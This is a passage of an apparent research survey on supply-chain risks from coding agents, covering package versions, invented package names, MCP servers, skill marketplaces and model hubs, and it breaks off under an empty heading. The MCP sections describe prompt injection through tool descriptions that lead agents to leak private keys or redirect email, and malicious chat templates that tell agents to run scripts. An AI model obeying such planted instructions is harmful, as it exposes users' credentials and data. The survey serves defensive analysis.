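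Agents already tend to install the latest release on the two registries where worms and malicious releases have done the most damage. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, leads agents to do the same in the other ecosystems. It intercepts the agent's change to a dependency list, compares each version with the registry, and rejects the change if a newer release exists. With YUL, stale runs ended on the latest release in 93% of cases for Opus and 96% for DeepSeek.

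Installing the newest version protects against known flaws but gives up the one advantage of an old version, avoiding malicious new releases. In Singla and colleagues' data, about 25 of every 1,000 versions that agents chose had a known vulnerability, and about 21 of those already had a fix. Suppose that every package suffers one malicious release a year, available for 100 minutes, as *keyv* 6.0.0 was. Installing the newest version at a random moment would then carry a 0.019% chance of getting the malicious release, or about 0.2 in 1,000. By this rough estimate, taking the newest version is better unless a malicious install does more than about 110 times as much harm as a known flaw.

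A malicious release may do enough harm to justify waiting before installing new versions. It can copy every credential on the machine as soon as it runs, whereas most programs with an outdated package never use the vulnerable part. But most packages go through a year without any malicious release, which favors installing new versions promptly. The right choice differs by package, and the case for waiting is strongest for the most popular and most attacked ones.

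A short wait removes most of the conflict. Postman's infected releases stayed available for almost eleven hours and *keyv*'s for under two, so a delay of a few days would have avoided both. Relying on a model's memory adds a further year or two of delay, which brings more known flaws and almost no extra safety. A sensible rule is a cooldown with an exception for security fixes, where the agent takes the newest release that is at least a few days old but moves sooner when a newer one fixes a flaw that matters to the project. YUL's rule doesn't allow this for exact versions, because it rejects any pin on a release older than the latest.

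An old version also protects less than it appears to. If an agent pins last year's *logger*, npm still fetches the newest version of *strings* that *logger* accepts, even if that version is poisoned. In GitHub Actions, agents usually write a label such as `v4`, which the action's owner can move to new code at any time, so even a label that is years behind can deliver a malicious change. YUL suggests using the identifier of one exact commit, which nobody can change afterward.

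### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes name packages that do not exist. The install fails unless an attacker has already registered the name, in which case the agent installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 almost 40,000 programming questions each and checked every package they named against the live registries. The table gives the share of package mentions in which the package did not exist when the model named it.

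| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% |

Spracklen and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment Churilov repeated, measured average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In Churilov's newer group, the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, has about the same rate as the commercial models. Commercial models have barely improved, though companies have since released stronger ones that Churilov did not test.

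His models answered questions and could not look anything up. An agent can query the registry before it installs and try another name if an install fails, so its rate of harmful installs could be lower or higher than the table suggests. Smaller models that people run on their own computers seem to do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models as invented. Only about half of those were missing from PyPI. The rest existed but looked suspicious, such as *pil*, which the models suggested instead of the real imaging package, Pillow.

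The danger depends on who registers the names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. He found a malware record for one of the 25 and did not inspect the contents of most of the others. If every invented name were equally likely to appear, about one package mention in 2,100 would be of a name registered after the models invented it. A single developer would rarely encounter such a name, but it would come up often across millions of agent sessions.

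Attackers can improve on those odds because different models invent some of the same package names. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 on PyPI and 16 on npm. Churilov's list of these names became public by accident, and he treated this as an experiment. Outsiders registered one of the 104, about the same rate as for unpublished names, but the groups were so small that he could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had already removed.

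An invented name has no dependents, so it appears in no dependency graph or ranking by reach. Yet it may be among the easiest nodes to harden. Socket, a security company, judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 npm names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names from an earlier version of his list open to registration. A registry could reserve those few dozen names.

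Checking that a package exists, as YUL does, stops installs of names that nobody owns. It does nothing once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists.

### Installs that leave no record

`npm install` and `uv add` add the package to the project's dependency list, but `pip install` and `npx` do not. An agent that needs a missing Python package can run `pip install`, see its tests pass, and finish with a working program but an incomplete dependency list. Lulla and Zhang point out that the agent may not mention the package in its reply either, so the developer learns of it only by reading the changes closely.

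Vangala and Malik find such gaps by comparing the packages an agent declares, the packages the package manager installs, and the packages the finished program opens as it runs. They call a package hidden if the program needs it but the agent never declared it. The largest mismatch was between what agents declared and what programs used, even though the prompt told agents to list every dependency, including transitive ones, with exact versions.

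Agents also often declare packages that the program never uses, and each of these still installs code from someone's account. A graph built from declared lists will therefore include some links the program does not need and omit some that it does need.

Even a recorded install may not be pinned to a specific version. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a survey of coding-agent configurations, found 1,063 setups that connect to MCP servers, and 24.5% of them declared a package without a version. The same line of configuration can therefore run different code from one day to the next.

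For worms, unrecorded installs matter most on the machines of people who publish packages. In the earlier example, Dana's *cli* could infect Ana because Ana had chosen to use it as a tool. If Ana's agent fetches *cli* for a single task, the same link exists while the command runs, which is long enough for a worm to take her token. Ana might never know that her agent had installed it, and the links between accounts would change daily without anyone deciding to change them.

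### Install rate and hours before removal

The number of installs of a bad release is roughly

exposure = *r* × *f* × *h*

where *r* is the number of installs per hour, *f* is the share of them that take the newest version, and *h* is the number of hours before the registry removes it. Doubling any of the three doubles the exposure. Agents can raise *r* by installing more often and *f* by installing without a lockfile. Only *h* is under the registry's control.

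Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne report in *Scikit-learn was downloaded 2B times in the last year* that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, averages 63 downloads per second, or 226,800 an hour. The other numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose 5% of ordinary installs and 90% of agent installs take a new release at once. The table compares a case with no agents to one where agents start 10% of the same total.

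| Time before removal | Exposure without agents | Exposure if agents start 10% of installs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 40 minutes (*keyv*) | 19,000 | 51,000 |
| 3 hours (Mistral) | 34,000 | 92,000 |
| 11 hours (Postman) | 125,000 | 337,000 |

Total downloads are the same in both columns, but exposure is 2.7 times as high with agents, which account for two-thirds of it. The share of installs that take the newest version matters more here than the total. The figures are install events, and the number of infected machines would be far lower.

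There is little data on how quickly people and machines take up new releases. The 61 npm and PyPI runs by Sharma and colleagues support a high *f* for an agent adding a package to a new project. For existing projects, *f* depends on lockfiles. One Postman build system without a proper lockfile installed AsyncAPI's infected packages an hour and 44 minutes after the first infected releases appeared.

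More frequent installs also make a worm more likely to spread across each link between accounts. In the earlier example, Ben's build system installed once a day and had a 4% chance of picking up a bad release that was available for one hour. If agents working in new sandboxes bring the total to ten fresh installs a day, the chance is 34%. For a release available for six hours, the chance rises from 22% to 92%. Such agents could push the reproduction number above 1 even if no package gained a new dependent, provided the sandboxes hold credentials. Installs in sandboxes without credentials raise the download count but don't spread the worm.

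Scikit-learn's downloads rose by 93% in a year. If the share of installs that take the newest version stays the same, a registry would have to remove bad releases in about half the time to keep exposure from rising. Across 40 data-science libraries, Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne found average growth of about 2.4% a month in the 16 months before the release of Claude Code and 5.4% a month in the 16 months after, or about 33% and 88% a year.

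Nobody can tell from download counts how much of this growth comes from agents, because PyPI counts each installation the same way, whether a person, an automated test or an agent started it. Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne looked for indirect evidence of agent use in the weekly downloads of five AI companies' Python libraries. After they removed long-term trends, the average correlation between downloads of these libraries and of the data-science libraries was 0.18 in the period after ChatGPT's launch and 0.37 after the release of Claude Code. The increase is consistent with agents driving some of the growth, but developers' busy and quiet weeks could produce the same pattern, and many programs that are not coding agents also use the companies' libraries.

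Counting the agents themselves also does not help estimate the share of installs they start. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) puts npm downloads of agent programs at 27.9 million a week, but the makers of several leading ones now steer users to installers that bypass npm. The true share could be well below or well above the 10% in the example. A company can measure its own share by having its agents fetch packages through a separate account on an internal mirror.

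### Agents that write and publish packages

Agents also help write the packages themselves. In 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages of 16 registries, 0.48% of commits (saved changes to the code) in August 2025 carried an explicit mark of AI involvement, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. By July 2026 the share was 5.32%. Nearly all of the growth came from developers who declared an AI's help. Commits that an agent made under its own name were about 0.4% of the total in both months.

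These are minimum figures, because many developers use AI without leaving a mark. Ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marked commits, and four out of five active repositories had none. About 6% of the 5,682 repositories contain instruction files that coding agents read when they start work. An attacker who gains write access to one of these repositories can change the instructions for every maintainer who uses an agent there.

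AI help with a commit need not weaken a package if a person checks the result. Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests merged in the summer of 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars. In 56% of them, no person other than the author had reviewed the change. Almost all of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot were reviewed, but fewer than half of those from Codex and Devin were. The sample is small and does not single out critical packages, so the rate for critical packages could be quite different.

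Unreviewed merges matter more where a project's own workflow publishes its releases, as *keyv*'s did in the ChainDrop attack. An agent that can merge changes into such a project can in effect publish releases, even if it has no registry credential. An attacker could do the same by taking over the agent's GitHub access or by planting text that misleads the agent into merging hostile code. Neither method would change npm's list of accounts for the package.

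Other agents run on maintainers' laptops, where they can usually read any file the maintainer can, including one that holds a publishing token. This combines both dangerous conditions, because the agent installs more packages than the maintainer would and does so with access to the token. In the 1,000-account example, the reproduction number rose from 2.495 to 4.45 when the ten popular accounts were twice as exposed as the rest. Agents could cause a similar increase if popular maintainers adopt them sooner than others do.

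Public registry data is not enough to confirm or rule this out. npm lists the accounts that can publish a package, but not whether a person, a script or an agent uses them. A registry or foundation would have to ask maintainers whether an agent can merge changes, start a release or read files on the machine where they keep a token. If two accounts have similar reach, the one with an agent that can do any of these things is probably more exposed, so it should be hardened first.

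## Agent tool and skill registries

MCP servers and skills make up much of the software that agents run without recording it in a project's dependency list. Both come from public registries younger than npm and PyPI. Researchers have mapped these registries only roughly and know even less about which tools agents use, but the maps show that a few shared components support most of the tools.

### From a listing to a running tool

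A person usually finds an MCP server in a directory, copies a few lines into an agent application's configuration file, and restarts the application. The application then either launches the server from an npm or PyPI package or connects to it at a web address. It gets a list of tools from the server and sends their names and descriptions to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool, and the application runs it.

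*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) covers 67,057 listings collected in mid-2025 from six directories, including npm. Four of the six only link to files stored elsewhere, and 99% of those links led to GitHub. Anyone who takes over a linked GitHub account can therefore change what visitors to the directory install.

The official registry also stores only descriptions. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry's backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory PulseMCP. The registry checks that a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) carries the name of the server in the listing. For one type of downloadable bundle, the listing must include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which the registry does not validate. Model Context Protocol expects other directories to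 copy the registry about once an hour and keep their own data. A bad entry could therefore appear on several sites within hours, and each site would have to remove its own copy.

Finding out which MCP servers an agent uses is harder than listing a project's packages. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, but the most common file name, `mcp.json`, accounts for only 30.7% of those files, so a company can't search for one standard name as it can with npm's `package.json`.

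### What can change between one start and the next

How much a server can change without anyone editing the configuration file depends on how the file identifies it.

| What the file contains | What can change without an edit |
|---|---|
| A package tagged "latest" | The server's code, at every start |
| A package name with no version | Little on a machine that has a saved copy, everything on a new machine |
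| A package with an exact version | The packages it depends on, when a machine installs it afresh |
| A container image with its fingerprint | Nothing inside the image |
| A web address | Everything, whenever the operator chooses |

Sources disagree about the second row. Aguara Watch, a company that scans tool directories, counted 502 listed servers that start through `npx` with no version, and says they fetch the newest release every time. But for MCP Pointer, one such server, *Fix auto-update* reports that `npx` kept users on the first version they installed, so the developers changed their instructions to request the latest one. Both accounts can be right, because `npx` can reuse a saved copy, and an agent in a new container has none. Even in a new container, npm may not pick the newest release. According to Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026), it picks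 the newest version that works with the installed version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

As with any package, fixing the server's version leaves its dependencies free to change. In a Lean community (2025) discussion that August, users of a server for the Lean proof language reported a failure. They started the server with `uvx`, Python's equivalent of `npx`. The server accepted any recent version of MCP's official Python development kit, and `uvx` had automatically installed a newer one. The maintainer fixed the problem by requiring one exact version. A malicious release of the kit could have reached the same users the same way.

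Chi's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends pinning npm and PyPI packages to an exact version and container images to a fingerprint. Remote servers have no such setting. Applications also fetch tool descriptions again when they restart, and Li and Gao found that none of the four applications they tested checked the new text.

The directory matters mainly when someone chooses a tool. Once a server is in the configuration file, a later compromise of the directory doesn't affect it unless the directory also hosts the server.

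### Tool descriptions that steer the agent

The model reads a tool's description, so an attacker can put instructions in it. In Li and Gao's example, the description of a tool that adds two numbers includes an instruction to first read the user's private login key and pass it along as a "sidenote". The tool's code contains nothing suspicious, so a scanner that looks only at code would miss the attack.

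Li and Gao tried this on four agent applications with up to three models each, running each combination five times. When the description told the model to misuse the application's own functions, such as reading files, the attack worked in all five runs for seven of the ten combinations. The other three all used GPT-4o, which often ignored the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes described the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed them anyway.

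Companies have since replaced these models, and a later test found lower attack success rates. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) ran 2,579 tests on four models and counted an attack as successful only if the records showed a leak or an unauthorized action. Poisoned descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs, malicious servers in 34.5%, and images containing hidden instructions in 38.7%. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of success, so the difference in rates doesn't show how much models improved.

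Descriptions also create links that dependency lists don't contain. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools before it chooses one, so a bad server can interfere with a good one. Suppose Ben's agent uses an email server from a large company and a calculator from a stranger. The calculator's description could include an instruction to send all email to the stranger's address, and Ben's next message would go there even if the agent never used the calculator. Li and Gao made this attack work in three of the four applications.

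Asking users to approve each tool before it runs offers some protection. All four applications that Li and Gao tested do this by default, but users can turn it off. In Majeed and colleagues' larger set, 62.8% of applications need no approval before a tool runs. Most let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, but 20.0% have neither safeguard. These figures count every application equally, however many people use it, so they do not measure the share of users without protection. Approval can fail when the attack is in the details. Three of Li and Gao's four applications hid those details by default, and a user might see only that the agent had sent an email.

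### How concentrated the servers are

*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest map of who uses which server. It covers 78,302 candidate servers and 662,693 declared dependencies, about 8.5 per candidate. It also collects 9,200 server entries from the configuration files of public projects and matches 5,975 of them to a candidate, which gives 5,138 distinct project-server pairs.

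The researchers published no measure of concentration, but their totals limit how many candidates could appear in the files they found. Even if every pair involved a different server, only 6.6% of the candidates would appear in a matched configuration. If each of the 3,225 unmatched entries also pointed to a different candidate, the share would rise to 10.7%. At least 89% of the candidates therefore appear in none of the files. The data are public, so counting the projects that use each server would show how concentrated use is among the rest. The files come only from public repositories, so they exclude settings on people's own computers and inside companies.

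Many listings are not working software. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six directories and rejected more than half as abandoned, empty or otherwise unusable. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 195 of 400 npm-based servers, drawn at random from a census of 24,135, ran when tested. Counting entries therefore overstates how many tools agents can choose from and how many nodes need protection.

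The working servers share a lot of code. Guo and colleagues found that 55.0% were written in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python, and that Java servers overwhelmingly used the Spring framework. Most servers also build on an official development kit, a library that handles communication between servers and applications. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of applications use one too. That share is split among official kits for seven languages, but judging by the language figures, the JavaScript and Python kits probably account for most of it.

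Downloads are also concentrated. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) identified 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Servers from registered companies, such as Microsoft's browser-control server, provide only 4.8% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, or 58%. The long tail is growing fast, partly because agents help write the servers in it. Of the servers created in February 2026, 62% showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% of those created in January 2025.

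Stein could find download data for only 3,854 of the servers, about 20%. Downloads also measure installations rather than use, and the data exclude remote servers and the ready-made connections inside products such as Claude's website. The data probably reflect which tools developers try more than which ones agents rely on every day.

### Remote servers and the companies that host them

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers and reached 76. Of those, 65 (85.5%) had addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web. Sohail measured the concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each provider's share:

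index = Σ *s*²

The index is 1 when one provider has the whole market and close to 0 when many small providers share it. The 76 servers have an index of 0.736, far above the 0.25 that Sohail treats as highly concentrated.

Most of that score comes from how Sohail chose the sample. Smithery, a directory that also hosts servers, supplied 150 of the 179 servers, and the official registry supplied the other 29. All 56 Smithery servers that responded were on Smithery's own domain, and none of the 20 that responded from the official registry were. If all 56 are behind Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, then so are 9 of the other 20 (45%), and the index for those 20 is 0.275, only just above the threshold. Twenty servers are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that Cloudflare's 85.5% share mostly reflects Smithery's choice of network.

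The measurement date is also doubtful. Sohail gives it as June 2025, but the official registry did not open until September 2025 and the paper cites a 2026 version of its scanning program, so the measurement may have taken place in June 2026. Either way, 76 servers is a tiny sample, because the scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 public MCP addresses in May 2026.

An address lookup can't show whether Cloudflare runs a server's code or only passes traffic to a machine elsewhere. A Cloudflare outage would affect both kinds of server, but an attacker who gained control of the hosting accounts could change the code only of servers that Cloudflare runs.

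Sohail also found that 53 of the 56 Smithery servers required a login before listing their tools. This keeps strangers out, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Sohail could scan only seven servers and found nothing wrong with them.

Servers found elsewhere look quite different. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 remote servers. Of the 414 tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard login system. Some let anyone who connected run commands on the machine. Of the 464 that responded in one scan, 41.6% were missing from the next, about three days later. A list of individual remote servers to protect would be out of date within a week, but the companies that host them change far less often.

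### From one bad server to a thousand bad skills

In September 2025 Koi Security reported that *postmark-mcp*, an npm package that lets agents send email, had been secretly copying every message to an outside address since version 1.0.16. Earlier versions were harmless. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, so a ranking by reach would not have picked it out. Stronger account security would not have helped, because the package's own publisher released the change. Users who had pinned an earlier version were not affected.

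The company GitGuardian found a flaw with much wider reach at Smithery in June 2025. When Smithery built a customer's server, it trusted a folder path supplied by the customer, even if it led outside the customer's project. GitGuardian used this flaw to read files on the build machine, including a credential that controlled more than 3,000 hosted servers. Smithery fixed the flaw within days, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone else had used it.

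Directories may still link to a GitHub account after its owner deletes or renames it, when the old name can become available to others. Li and Gao found 516 listings that an attacker could have taken over this way, about 1% of those in the four link-only directories. They also found nine GitHub tokens that developers had pasted into public configuration examples on the directory *mcp.so*, five of which still worked. When they checked again after reporting the problem, only one expired token was left.

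The largest known attack on agent tool and skill registries was the ClawHavoc campaign. Attackers filled ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, with skills whose names resembled popular ones. Some showed fake error messages that persuaded users to paste in a command, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Attackers can use either a skill's instructions or its scripts, which *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) calls the instruction channel and the code channel.

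Counts of malicious skills vary by source and date. Koi Security's first audit, published on February 1, 2026, found 341 among 2,857 skills, or 12%. A later count found at least 824 among more than 10,700. *ASTELD* (2026) credits that count to the security company Bitdefender, while *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) credits it to Koi. By February 5, Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 to the campaign. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a separate scan that confirmed only 76, because its researchers checked skills by hand and did not have time to check them all. That scan counted each copy of a skill that attackers had republished under new names.

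According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), twelve accounts published the 1,184 malicious skills, and one of them published 677, or 57%. *ASTELD* attributes 354 to the most active attacker. Whichever figure is right, blocking one account early would have kept out a large share of the malicious skills, but the attackers could have opened another, because ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old.

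Unlike the attackers behind the npm worms, who needed to steal accounts that already had users, attackers on ClawHub could start with no users and attract them, partly by inflating download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above the real ones. Hardening the accounts of established skill authors would not have stopped them. The node to protect was the marketplace, through its rules on who can publish and how it ranks skills.

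Marketplaces differ in how much they check skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that ClawHub's current checks include a malware scan, a scanner from Nvidia that looks for hidden instructions, and five judgments by a language model. SkillHub scores skills for security and general quality, and SkillsMP publishes no evaluation data.

### Which nodes reach furthest

The table ranks the candidates by how much an attacker with full control of each could reach. Only the first and last rankings have much evidence to support them.

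| Rank | Node | What a compromise would reach | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official development kits | New installs of most servers, and of most applications that connect to them | How quickly each kit's users take new releases |
| 2 | Hosting platforms | Every server they run, including ones that users set up long ago | How often agents use each server |
| 3 | Popular servers | Their own users, plus the other tools connected to the same agents | Downloads for about 80% of servers, and actual use for nearly all |
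| 4 | Directories and skill marketplaces | Mostly people who choose a new tool while the bad entry is up | How many installs start at each directory |
| 5 | Single authors | Usually a few users | Installs per author |

The development kits come first because they reach both the servers and the applications. They are also ordinary packages, so the methods for measuring package reach work on them without changes. However, a bad release would spread only as fast as machines install new versions, and an application that ships with a fixed copy of the kit would not pick it up until its next update.

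Hosting platforms come next because their users cannot stay on an older version. An attacker with Smithery's stolen credential could have changed thousands of servers at once, and each would have run the new code on its next request. Popular servers rank lower because each is a single program, though a server that many agents start with the "latest" tag ranks almost as high.

Directories reach fewer people at any one time, but three of them supplied over two-thirds of the 6,137 servers that *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined. The official registry may deserve to rank higher as more directories copy it. Marketplaces that store the skills themselves could also rank higher, since an attacker inside one could alter every skill it offers, not just add new ones.

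Individual authors come last because most have few users. But those who maintain popular servers belong in third place with their servers, and an author who can also publish a development kit belongs in first.

Existing defenses do not follow this order. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sorted known protections by the part of the system where they work. They found that most guard individual tools, with gaps in the protection of registries and the software supply chain, which include the kits and directories.

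Data on actual use could change the middle of the ranking. If agents do most of their work through remote servers or the connections built into products such as Claude and ChatGPT, the download counts miss it, and hosting platforms might belong in first place. If most of the work runs on developers' own machines, popular servers could matter more than any host. The companies that make the applications could settle this, since their software starts the servers and runs the tools.

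## Model-hosting hubs

Agents and the programs they write also fetch models by name. Most open models come from Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies on the platform. A model hub resembles a package registry, but most links between models work differently from links between packages, so the nodes need protecting in a different order.

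### What a program fetches

Each model is a Git repository (a set of files with a recorded history) with a two-part name, the account and the model (Saraf and Balassiano, *Model Namespace Reuse*, 2025). A program that loads the model may fetch several kinds of file, and an attacker could use any of them.

| File | Its job | What a malicious change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the model's learned numbers | Alter its answers or, in pickle files, run code during loading |
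| Configuration | Describes the model's structure | Point the loading program to hostile Python files |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers and back | Alter the text that goes in or comes out |
| Chat template | Wraps each conversation in a set format | Add instructions that the user never sees |
| Custom code | Runs designs that the library doesn't support | Anything the user's account can do |

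People tend to treat the smaller files as settings. A news report on Blizine describes an attack that changes only the tokenizer, a plain text file that people deploy with the model.

The hub has no equivalent of npm's version ranges, so a program gets the newest revision unless the developer pins one, ideally by its commit identifier.

### Copy links and live links

Developers often fine-tune an existing model (train it further on their own data), merge it with another, or compress it so that it runs on smaller machines. Each process produces new weights in a new repository. The link to the parent is a copy link, because later changes to the parent don't affect the new model. A program that loads a model by name has a live link, because it receives whatever the account publishes next.

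Suppose Erin publishes a model called *base*. Farid fine-tunes it into *support*, and Gita compresses *support* into *support-mini*, which Ana's web service loads by name. Hugo publishes *polite*, an adapter for *base*. An adapter holds only a small set of changes, so a program that uses it usually has to load the original model as well. On Monday a thief takes over Erin's account and replaces *base* with a poisoned version, which the hub removes on Wednesday.

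| Model or program | Link to *base* | Effect of the poisoned version |
|---|---|---|
| *support*, made last month | Copy | None |
| *support-mini*, made last month | Copy of a copy | None |
| Ana's service, which loads *support-mini* | None that is live | None |
| A program that loads *base* by name | Live | Receives it when it next loads from the hub |
| A program that loads *base* at an older commit | Pinned | None |
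| A program that uses *polite* with the newest *base* | Live, through the adapter | Receives it when it next loads from the hub |
| A fine-tuned model that someone makes on Tuesday | Copy | Poisoned, even after Wednesday |

If *base* were a package, the thief who stole Erin's account could reach Ana's service through *support* and *support-mini*. Because it is a model, the thief would need Gita's account instead, even though no other model descends from hers.

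The last row shows the drawback of copies. Removing a bad package stops new installs and lets dependents recover with their next update, but removing a bad model does not change the models people have already made from it. If *base* had a flaw from the start, *support* and *support-mini* could both carry it, and Farid and Gita would have to rebuild their own models even after Erin corrected *base*.

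### The family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest published map of these links, covering 1.86 million models. It groups models into family trees using the parent models that uploaders declared. Most large trees are broad, with many models made directly from one parent, though some branches run to nearly 40 generations.

Most of the fine-tuned models they counted had only one known generation of ancestors. They found 191,072 parent-child pairs, which is also the number of fine-tuned models with a known parent, since each model in these trees has only one. Only 40,922 of these models (21%) also had a known grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) had a known great-grandparent. By contrast, the average npm package in 2018 depended on about 80 others, mostly indirectly.

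The map misses every link that an uploader didn't declare. It also treats different sizes of one company's model as separate families, even if they share training data and methods. Better documentation would help, but Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's description is about half as long as its parent's. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tested automatically generated lists of models' components and found them only moderately complete, even for the 269 best-documented models.

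Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, is now the most common parent of derivative models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, excluding compressed re-uploads and models with five or fewer downloads. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that Alibaba's own count for Qwen was over 300,000. Alibaba gave no method, but it may have included models on other hubs or models with no declared parent.

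Neither total measures what a thief could do with Qwen's publishing account, because the existing fine-tuned and compressed models are copies and would not change. Qwen gained about 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so a poisoned release that stayed up for a day could pass to at most about 200 new repositories. The real number would be much smaller, because Qwen has more than 460 models and many developers work from files they already have. The larger danger is to programs that load Qwen models directly or through adapters.

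### Whose files people download

Download counts come closer to measuring live links, though they also include people who download a file once and keep it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. The 200 most downloaded models of each week came to 2,875 different models, about one in 300 of those in the study, and accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

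Hugging Face's own 2026 analysis found a more extreme concentration, with 1.5% of repositories accounting for 99.2% of downloads. That would be about 45,000 repositories if the hub held 3 million. The two results measure different things, but both point to a short list of models that matter. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the company's findings, also mentions coding agents as a growing source of traffic but doesn't give their share.

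Many of the most downloaded files come from accounts that did not train the model. Among models released in the year to August 2025, *lmstudio-community* had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. The account republishes other companies' models in formats that run on ordinary computers. Together with two similar accounts, *comfy* and *mlx-community*, it had over 22% of downloads, but a list of the companies that train important models would omit all three.

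Over the whole period, *Bingsu*, an individual's account, had 5.3% of downloads, close to Google's 6.5%. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that individuals and groups without a clear home country accounted for about half of all downloads.

Longpre and colleagues calculated these shares after excluding downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software repeatedly fetches old models that nobody uses. For example, the tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, automatically download a small model called OPT-125M. Excluding these downloads makes sense for measuring popularity, but a ranking of security risks should include them. An automated test that fetches the newest revision on every run would download a malicious revision if someone published one, and most machines infected by the November 2025 npm worm were build systems.

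According to The AI Wire, models with under a billion parameters (learned numbers) account for 83% of all downloads, and no model from 2026 is in the top 25. The accounts that publish these small, older models may have more live links than the makers of the newest large ones.

### Unsafe files and the scanners that check them

Pickle files can run code as they load, so hubs scan them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested four scanners, two of which check files on Hugging Face, against 133 ways of hiding harmful instructions in a pickle file. At least two scanners missed nearly all of them. A clean result was therefore weak evidence of safety at the time, though the scanners may have improved since.

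The safetensors format removes this risk from the weights, but converting old files to it normally requires opening them first. Trail of Bits (2023) reviewed the safetensors library and found that a hostile file could run code in its conversion tool. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described a similar weakness in a conversion service on the hub. An attacker could submit a malicious model, take over the service's automated account, and use it to propose changes to any repository. Owners would still have had to accept those changes, but they had reason to trust the account.

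Newer formats also have security gaps. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public repositories on November 26 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. Three had chat templates that instructed coding agents to run a malicious script. The other two, which had 1,946 of the downloads, contained a hidden program that the model's loading software ignored.

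The owner of those two models activated the program later, on November 26, with a new template that made the models tell users to run a command that started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that anyone who had downloaded the files earlier had the hidden program but not the trigger. A scan for known tricks can miss others, so five is a minimum count of the malicious models on the hub. But these five reached few people, as most malicious packages do.

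### Fake models and abandoned names

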